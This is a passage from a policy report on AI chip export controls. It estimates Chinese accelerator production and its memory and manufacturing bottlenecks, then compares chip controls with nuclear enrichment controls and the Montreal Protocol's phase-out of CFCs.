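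Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2026 differ partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report published by Gulf News, says Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, including dies in stock. That would be enough for about 800,000 of Huawei's main accelerators, which contain two dies each. By July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources expected about 1.5 million finished chips, which would need nearly twice as many dies as the earlier plan.

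Epoch AI also estimates 1.5 million, by adding up how many accelerators each source of memory could support. Half of its total is a production target that the press had already reported, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
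| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | about 350,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |

The last column is the number of units multiplied by each chip's rated speed, which is about half that of an H100 for both 950 models and four-fifths for the 910C. On these figures, about 44% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 still depends on foreign memory. The estimate for smuggled memory is the weakest. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in smuggling, and calls the result highly speculative.

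Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges, that computing power share is at most 6%.

Cambricon's output is easier to estimate because the company publishes an annual report. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of these were cheap chips for small devices, based on their revenue and average price, which leaves roughly 110,000 of the company's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, of which up to 300,000 would be the 590 or its successor. If all 300,000 were 590s, they would equal about 78,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon also has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

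Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes smuggled accelerators and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. Bernstein puts China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of America's. Epoch AI's figures imply at most about 7%, since five American companies own over 70% of the world total. The two estimates probably count different chips, but China is far behind America by either one.

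### What one Ascend can do

The 950DT, Huawei's best accelerator, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its score under the American export rules would be

TPP = 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

This is more than three times the score of Nvidia's H20 and about half that of the H200. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT on 4-bit numbers, which AI companies increasingly use to run finished models.

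Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192, whereas a standard Nvidia rack links 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's system share slower connections. Software is another weakness. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. It has since adapted its V4 model to run on Ascend. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for total 950DT production in 2026.

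### Which input limits production

To apply the bottleneck formula to the 910C, one first has to estimate how many working dies SMIC gets from a wafer. Defects fall at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(area of large die ÷ area of small die)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so its yield would be

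0.70^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18%

About 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, and about 14 would work. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks during the year. If SMIC used every one of those wafers for the 910C, the limits would be:

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Needed per 910C | Chips this would allow |
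|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 10.1 million | 2 | about 5 million |
| Chinese HBM stacks | 2 million | 8 | 250,000 |

SMIC would need only about 5% of its advanced wafers to make enough AI chips for the available HBM. Even if its yield were half as high, memory supply would still limit production far more than wafer supply. Neither study gives comparable figures for packaging, which could reduce total production further.

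Huawei has responded by redesigning its chips. The 950DT uses four HBM stacks instead of eight, and the 950PR uses no standard HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR to process a user's request, which depends less on fast memory than generating the answer does. Both chips also have smaller dies, of about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield from 18% to 35% on the same assumptions.

These changes may explain why DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagrees about the bottleneck. He told investors that the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 would be a lack of advanced chip manufacturing, according to United Daily News. He could be right about chips like the 950PR, because more HBM would not increase their production, and SMIC also has to supply phone makers and Cambricon.

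Prices suggest that HBM is still the main problem for Huawei's best chips. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report from September 2026, says the quoted price of a 950DT card had risen by 20–50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that one stack of smuggled HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, over two-fifths of the card's price. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory and told them that its next flagship chip will rely largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. These accounts come from unnamed dealers and customers, and nobody knows how much HBM the dealers trade.

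### SMIC's factories and Chinese HBM

SMIC's best process in large-scale production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. SMIC's next process should increase this density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects the company to remain at the 5- to 7-nanometre level until at least 2030.

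SMIC can still make many more chips of this kind. The *Wall Street Journal* report says Chinese chipmakers want to raise their advanced output from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. The plan depends on machines that China may not be able to buy or maintain.

CXMT is starting from a lower base in HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that it used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator. These two adjustments reduce its estimate of how many accelerators Huawei will make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three-quarters.

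More memory will only partly close the gap with Nvidia, which Epoch AI splits into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much computing power in total. In 2028 it would have 11 times as much HBM and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, or about 100 times as much in total. By then SMIC's older processes would limit Huawei almost as much as the memory shortage.

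### The EUV prototype

China would need EUV machines to catch up with TSMC by the usual method. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Huawei was helping to coordinate the project, and the team had taken parts from older ASML machines. Precise optics were among the hardest components to reproduce.

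Generating the light is an early step. The machine must then focus it into an accurate pattern, align dozens of layers and keep doing so for thousands of wafers with few breakdowns. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV reached the market only in 2019. China can copy a design it knows will work, so it might need less time. The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Analysts quoted by the *Wall Street Journal* expected China to need at least ten years to match today's machines.

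Huawei is also developing a method called LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuitry to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. It plans to use the method in phone chips first, and not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies, because both dies in a pair must work. If 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies worked, only about 1.4% of random pairs would be good, although testing the dies before stacking would help. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines used for stacking. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

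### Did foreign controls cause the build-up?

China was planning its own chip industry long before the controls. A national science plan in 2006 made chipmaking equipment one of 16 priority projects, and China set up its first chip fund in 2014. Under the Made in China 2025 programme, it then aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend accelerators in 2018, the year before the United States put it on the Entity List.

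These plans gave Chinese designers little reason to use Chinese factories. Huawei had TSMC make its early Ascend chips, and in 2021 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied only about 17% of the country's chip demand. The controls changed what companies were willing to buy. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Cambricon's sales of the 590 more than quadrupled in 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20. The global AI boom and Beijing's pressure on buyers also contributed, so it is impossible to say how much of the growth the controls caused.

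A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but a ban on HBM or lithography machines limits how many of them it can serve. Patel and colleagues calculate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the HBM controls, because SMIC would have had to give up nearly all its other advanced customers to make that many. It still suggests that the controls have so far slowed Chinese production more than they have helped it. Chinese negotiators apparently also consider HBM the most important restriction, since they asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

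Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who say that China will keep replacing foreign chips with domestic ones whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. A state newspaper has an interest in calling the controls futile. But if the claim is right, it also undermines the American case for selling H200s to slow substitution.

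### What state ownership changes

TSMC and ASML obey American rules partly because they could lose American suppliers and customers, but SMIC has less left to lose. Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and American customers 7.8%, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. SMIC was using 97.3% of its capacity, so other buyers could probably replace the Americans. The United States has also barred its investors from buying SMIC's shares, but Chinese state funds can supply the capital instead.

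Chinese law and the Communist Party's position let Beijing direct private companies even when it owns no shares in them, as it does with buyers of Nvidia's chips. Ownership matters mainly because the state can accept lower profits for years. Patel and colleagues note that phone chips make better business sense for SMIC than large AI dies with low yields, so a private owner might refuse the AI work. The state has also reportedly encouraged Huawei and other chip companies to license manufacturing techniques to each other.

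The state does not act as a single owner, however, because Shanghai, Hefei and Shenzhen each support their own companies. Huawei's factories may also compete with SMIC for engineers and machines. This wastes money but makes the industry harder to restrict from abroad. If the United States cut off CXMT alone, Chinese packaging companies such as JCET could take over some steps in making HBM, so Patel and colleagues want the controls to cover the whole country.

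The remaining foreign influence will shrink as Chinese suppliers replace imports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that governments have limited time to use the concentration of chipmaking to control AI hardware. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but more than half of its output in 2026.

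Foreign governments also have little control over who receives Huawei's chips. The company is looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because they had probably been made with American technology. BIS could try to punish a data centre in Malaysia that ignored the warning, but it cannot stop Huawei from selling the chips.

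## Uranium enrichment: a precedent with few, mostly state-owned suppliers

Governments have tried since 1946 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling who can enrich uranium. Four companies now do nearly all of the world's commercial enrichment, but many ordinary engineering firms can make parts for the centrifuges. Governments own most of the enrichment capacity, whereas private investors own Nvidia, ASML and most of TSMC.

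### Why enrichment is the step to control

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5%, and a bomb typically uses about 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them by weight. It turns the uranium into a gas and spins it very fast in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules towards the wall. Because the molecules differ in weight by less than 1%, each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect thousands of them.

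The industry measures this effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.25%, a kilogram of 4% reactor fuel takes about 5.8 SWU and a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 208. A bomb's worth, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, is about 28 kilograms at 90%:

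28 × 208 ≈ 5,800 SWU

A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that fuel takes about 116,000 separative work units (SWU). A plant that can supply one reactor could use the same machines to make enough material for 20 bombs a year.

Making reactor fuel also takes most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. A plant needs about 27 kilograms of 4% fuel to make a kilogram at 90%, if its waste is as rich as natural uranium. Enriching that fuel takes 27 × 5.8 ≈ 157 separative work units (SWU), or three-quarters of the 208 SWU needed to make the kilogram from natural uranium.

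For this reason, as Sastry and colleagues explain, non-proliferation policy concentrates on enrichment capacity. That capacity largely determines a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. With 5,000 early centrifuges, each doing 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year, a state would need about 14 months starting from natural uranium, but only three and a half months starting from a stock of reactor fuel.

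The other steps in making a nuclear bomb are harder to control than enrichment. Many countries mine uranium, and bomb designs are easy to copy. A state can also avoid enrichment by making plutonium in a reactor, so governments have to control reactors and the plants that process their spent fuel.

### Who owns the enrichment plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly on enriched uranium and the plants that made it. Private contractors such as Union Carbide ran the plants but did not own them. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964, but the government did not sell its enrichment business, USEC, to private investors until 1998.

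USEC was also the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed privatizing USEC because a private company with its own plants would gain from slowing those purchases. In 1999 USEC asked for public money to continue as agent. The purchases went ahead and had disposed of 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium by 2013, but the government had to keep bargaining with a company it had once owned. USEC closed its last large plant in 2013 and went bankrupt the next year.

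Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, under joint control, through a company called Urenco. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it today, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the rest. A committee of the three governments has to agree on security, safeguards and any transfer of the technology, so the German government has the same veto as the other two without owning a share. Urenco now runs the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States, under another treaty that protects the centrifuge designs.

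| Supplier | Owner | Approximate share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russian state | 44% |
| Urenco | British and Dutch governments, E.ON and RWE | 29% |
| CNNC | Chinese state | 14% |
| Orano | French state (about 90%) and others | 12% |

Rosatom's share comes from the Stimson Center's *Disruption and the Nuclear Industry* (2024), and the others come from industry figures for 2022. The shares have probably changed little since, because new plants take years to build. These shares give an HHI of about 3,100, compared with about 3,900 for high-bandwidth memory. Governments own almost 90% of capacity, counting their stakes in Urenco and Orano proportionally.

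Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*, write that Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States have over half of the world's "enrichment and conversion capacity". Conversion is the earlier step that turns uranium into gas. If Russia and China together have 58% of enrichment capacity, the five countries can't have over half of that capacity alone.

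State ownership has helped Rosatom mainly as an exporter. Helmeci and Goldman report that the Russian government is lending Bangladesh about 90% of the cost of two reactors, which is expected to be at least $12.6 billion in total. A country that buys a Russian reactor usually buys Russian fuel for it too. Westinghouse, an American company, began work on alternative fuel for these reactors in the 1990s, but Ukraine didn't stop buying Russian fuel until 2020.

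The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium from August 2024 but allowed exceptions until 2028 because it could not replace the supply at once. The Stimson Center found that American imports from Russia had risen from 588 tonnes in 2022 to 702 tonnes in 2023 as power companies stocked up, much as Chinese factories did before the controls on lithography machines. The price of enrichment rose from $47.50 per separative work unit (SWU) in June 2020 to $174 in June 2024. In November 2024, Russia responded to the ban by restricting its uranium exports to the United States.

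### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under international safeguards. The treaty doesn't list the equipment. Fifteen states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to discuss how to apply the rule (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

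In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Neither India nor France, a major supplier, had signed the NPT. Seven supplier states, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. The states became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments.

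The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) divides its guidelines into two parts. The first covers items made only for nuclear use, such as enrichment equipment. These are called "trigger list" items because exporting one triggers safeguards in the receiving country. The second covers dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers, which ordinary factories also need. The group added this part in 1991–92, after the existing controls had failed to stop Iraq, an NPT member that had accepted inspections, from secretly buying equipment for a weapons programme.

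NSG members agree on the lists, but each government decides which licences to grant. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a government that refuses an export tells the others so they can refuse it too. Without this rule, a buyer could keep applying until one supplier agreed.

Bromley and Brockmann (2025) call the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) an informal group. It decides by consensus, so one member can block a change, but it has no court and no power to punish a member that breaks the guidelines. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to an Indian reactor although nearly all the other members objected. China has built reactors in Pakistan that other members consider contrary to the guidelines. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from some of its rules, even though it had been formed in response to an Indian nuclear test.

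The NSG has no inspectors. The IAEA sends inspectors to declared nuclear sites to check that the operator's records match the material:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

A persistent gap could come from poor measurement, theft, or the state diverting material to a weapon. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council but can't block an export. But the two systems depend on each other. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies*, a country must accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards before NSG members will sell it items made for nuclear use. The NSG guidelines, which the IAEA publishes, also require the buyer's government to formally promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive.

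AI chip controls have an equivalent of the NSG's licences but no international inspectorate like the IAEA.

### The Khan network

The three governments controlled who could buy Urenco's centrifuge technology, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a subcontractor, was able to take the designs. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for FDO, a private engineering company that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant, translating German documents on its newest centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

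The list of suppliers was as valuable as the designs. No member of Urenco would have sold Pakistan a centrifuge. But a centrifuge of that period had only about a hundred parts, and other industries used many of the same materials and components. Pakistan bought:

- vacuum valves and a system for feeding gas into the centrifuges from companies in Switzerland;
- about 6,500 tubes of very strong steel from a Dutch company that made car transmissions;
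- inverters, which control the speed of an electric motor, from the British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric.

Many of these sales needed no licence, because the export lists of the time covered only complete centrifuges and specially designed parts. A member of the British parliament asked about the inverters in 1978, and Britain then restricted them. Pakistan turned to electronic parts from Canada to build its own inverters. By the mid-1980s it could make weapons-grade uranium, about ten years after Khan's return.

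Khan then became a supplier. From the late 1980s his network sold designs, parts or complete centrifuges to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 machines of a newer type, and the network divided the work among companies in several countries. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made metal parts and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia was not in the NSG, and it had no comprehensive export-control law until 2010. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and power supplies, a South African company built pipework, and traders in Dubai handled the shipments.

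In October 2003 German and Italian officials diverted the ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. For the newer centrifuges, it had received mostly casings and other stationary parts, and it still lacked the rotors, which spin at very high speed and are much harder to make.

Khan's customers could therefore get around Urenco's control of finished centrifuges, but they still needed the most difficult parts and engineers who could make the machines run. Pakistan had both and succeeded, while Libya had money and designs but never enriched a useful amount of uranium. Because the easier parts had many suppliers, controlling any one supplier caused only a delay.

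The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which, unlike the NSG guidelines, legally obliges every country to have effective export controls. But officials still have to find a few suspicious orders among a vast number of ordinary ones. In *The Private Sector as a Non-Proliferation Asset*, Bowen describes how procurement networks approach manufacturers, brokers, shipping companies and insurers around the world. His Project Alpha at King's College London has helped companies to recognise such orders since 2011.

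Even companies in Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) countries still supply firms that buy for nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) traced supplies to 87 Indian companies that had bought goods for more than one such facility. Between January 2017 and July 2019, 92% of these supplies came from companies in NSG countries, including Germany, China and the United States. The Indian companies also have ordinary customers, so this doesn't prove that the goods went into weapons or broke any rule.

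China's EUV prototype likewise depends on former engineers of a foreign company and on that company's parts. But an EUV machine has around 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only Zeiss has made well enough for large-scale production. A lithography machine that often breaks down or prints inaccurately also can't sustain a competitive chip factory, whereas a slow, unreliable centrifuge can still produce material for a bomb.

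### Counting suppliers in the two industries

Sastry and colleagues argue that AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear technology because they have fewer suppliers. They write that each dual-use good under the NSG's controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas some stages of chip production have one. They take the range from an edited handbook, *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (Doyle, 2019). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the same range and compares it with one to three companies at many stages of chip production. Belfield also co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, so his figure doesn't independently confirm theirs.

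The comparison makes chips look more favourable than they are, because it sets the parts for nuclear equipment against the most concentrated stages of chipmaking. Comparing similar levels gives a smaller difference:

| Level | Nuclear | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest steps | Four companies with nearly all enrichment capacity | One maker of EUV machines, one dominant foundry, three makers of HBM |
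| Parts and materials | 6 to 59 manufacturers of each dual-use good | One dominant supplier of insulating film; many suppliers of neon and power components |

Chip production is still more concentrated at the hardest steps. At the lower level, the number of manufacturers matters less than whether any of them is outside the agreement. If 20 companies make a valve and 19 refuse to sell it, the buyer can still get it from the last one, provided that company can make enough. *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (Project Alpha, King's College London, 2016) counted manufacturers in countries outside the NSG to show where controlled goods were available without a member's licence. The same problem grows for chips as Chinese companies learn to make HBM and factory equipment.

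### Where the comparison with chips fails

The American government owned the enrichment plants before a civilian nuclear industry existed, so it could refuse sales without taking business away from anyone. Private companies were already selling AI accelerators around the world when the first controls were imposed. Blocked sales cost these companies money, and they can lobby against the controls or design a chip that complies with them, as Nvidia did.

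The markets also differ greatly in size. About 61 million SWU of annual capacity, at the June 2024 price, is worth

61 million × $174 ≈ $10.6 billion

The four largest American accelerator designers spent nearly five times as much on components alone in 2025. A new enrichment company would be competing for a small market against government-backed suppliers, whereas a company that could match TSMC or SK Hynix would earn enormous sums. Higher potential earnings draw more investment into substitutes, and smuggling is easier to hide in a larger trade. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips also aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports can't find them.

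Technical progress has two opposite effects. Accelerators become obsolete within a few years, so a country that can't buy new ones falls behind quickly. Enriched uranium from 1980 is still good enough for a bomb. But AI developers also keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved roughly every eight months. At that rate,

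chips needed after two years = 10,000 × (1/2)^(24 ÷ 8) = 1,250

The uranium calculation at the start of this section depends on physics and gives the same result every year, but the computation needed for a particular AI capability falls over time. A limit on chips can therefore delay that capability but can't prevent it permanently.

Theft also matters more for AI, because a stolen model is ready to run, while someone who has a bomb design still needs the uranium.

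AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear model altogether. It calls the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. The article argues that plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition but chips don't, because smugglers already take them to China and Chinese companies will eventually make their own.

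Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment plants are hard to build and run. Advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason. The nuclear cartel's control is imperfect, since Pakistan and North Korea both acquired the ability to enrich uranium with the help of smuggling and copied designs.

The article's point about strategic value is better. A first nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. The article uses this to argue that AI doesn't need a non-proliferation regime, but it also means that chip controls can tolerate more leakage. If smugglers supply a tenth of the accelerators a country wants, it gets roughly a tenth of the computing power, whereas a tenth of Pakistan's centrifuges would still have produced a bomb eventually. This would change if some level of AI gave its first owner a lasting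 advantage, which the article considers possible but unproven.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works repeatedly mention the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: the leading role of private companies, the speed of AI development, the difficulty of inspecting software and the lack of a shared fear like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, partly because researchers can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Her selection criteria favour this conclusion. She excluded works that made no recommendations or discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, so an article that simply rejected the comparison was less likely to qualify.

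Several of the works she reviews conclude that governments should control hardware because software is hard to inspect. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

Another paper, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, is about why countries accept such controls. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. It promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. American chip controls offer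 China no such exchange, though some proposed chip treaties would.

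## Chlorofluorocarbons: a precedent with few private producers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit how much each country could produce and use. Private companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas states own most of its uranium enrichment capacity. The largest CFC producers fought controls for over a decade, then came to support them and helped to make the treaty work.

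### A small group of producers

General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s, and the American chemical company DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They don't burn, are barely toxic and cost little to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean electronic parts.

DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Its world share was still 20–25% in December 1986 (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, 1986). The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* gives world output in 1985 as 2.28 billion pounds (about 1.03 million tonnes), about 30% of it made in the United States.

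Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. Smaller companies also made CFCs, and in 1987 and 1988 thirteen producers founded the industry's joint programmes for testing replacement chemicals, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

These figures put a ceiling on the industry's HHI. If no company was larger than DuPont and DuPont had at most 25%, the highest possible score is that of four equal firms:

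4 × 25² = 2,500

High-bandwidth memory scores about 3,900 today. Worldwide, the CFC industry was therefore less concentrated than several stages of accelerator production. Regional CFC markets were more concentrated because CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price.

### How the treaty limits production

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, with at least two-thirds of world CFC consumption between them, had ratified it. It did so in January 1989. Unlike the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the protocol is legally binding and limits total quantities. It caps each member's production and also its consumption:

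consumption = production + imports − exports

Each chemical counts according to the damage it does to ozone. CFC-11, used mainly in foam, has a weight of 1, while the solvent CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 800. A tonne counts as consumed in the year a country makes or imports it, even if it sits in a warehouse. Officials can therefore work out consumption from the records of producers and traders, without inspecting the people who use the chemicals or the products containing them.

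Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986, imported 10,000 and exported 30,000. Its consumption was

100,000 + 10,000 − 30,000 = 80,000 tonnes

Under a 50% cut, a country that had produced 100,000 tonnes and consumed 80,000 may produce 50,000 and consume 40,000. If it produces the full 50,000 and imports 5,000, it must export at least 15,000 to stay within its consumption limit. An importing country in the treaty must count those 15,000 tonnes towards its own limit, so they remain controlled. A buyer outside the treaty has no limit, so the original text barred members from subtracting exports to non-members, starting in 1993. If this country sent its 15,000 tonnes to non-members, its consumption would count as 55,000. A 1990 amendment banned exports to non-members altogether.

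Members also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Staying outside the treaty meant losing suppliers and customers. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the national limit among producers and importers according to their 1986 volumes.

Governments tightened the limits twice within five years:

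| Agreement | Limits for industrialised countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No increase from 1989; 20% cut from 1993; 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995; 85% cut from 1997; no production from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994; no production from 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. They had argued that industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and should pay for the transition. In London the industrialised countries agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of giving up CFCs, but they refused to make their companies license the replacement technology. The fund also paid producers to close, and in 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to shut down its CFC factories.

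### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A chlorine atom survives the reaction that destroys ozone, so it can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but lobbied against regulation in the meantime.

DuPont attributed its later change of position to scientific evidence. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". An international panel then reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3% since 1969 over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Less than three weeks after Heckert's statement,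 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

But DuPont had already supported international limits in September 1986, when scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, discovered the year before. Science played some part in that decision too. DuPont explained in a position statement that it had earlier thought there was time for more research, because ozone loss would be gradual and world CFC production was not growing. By the mid-1980s production was growing again. In June 1986 two of the company's scientists began to model the effects and found significant ozone loss in almost every case.

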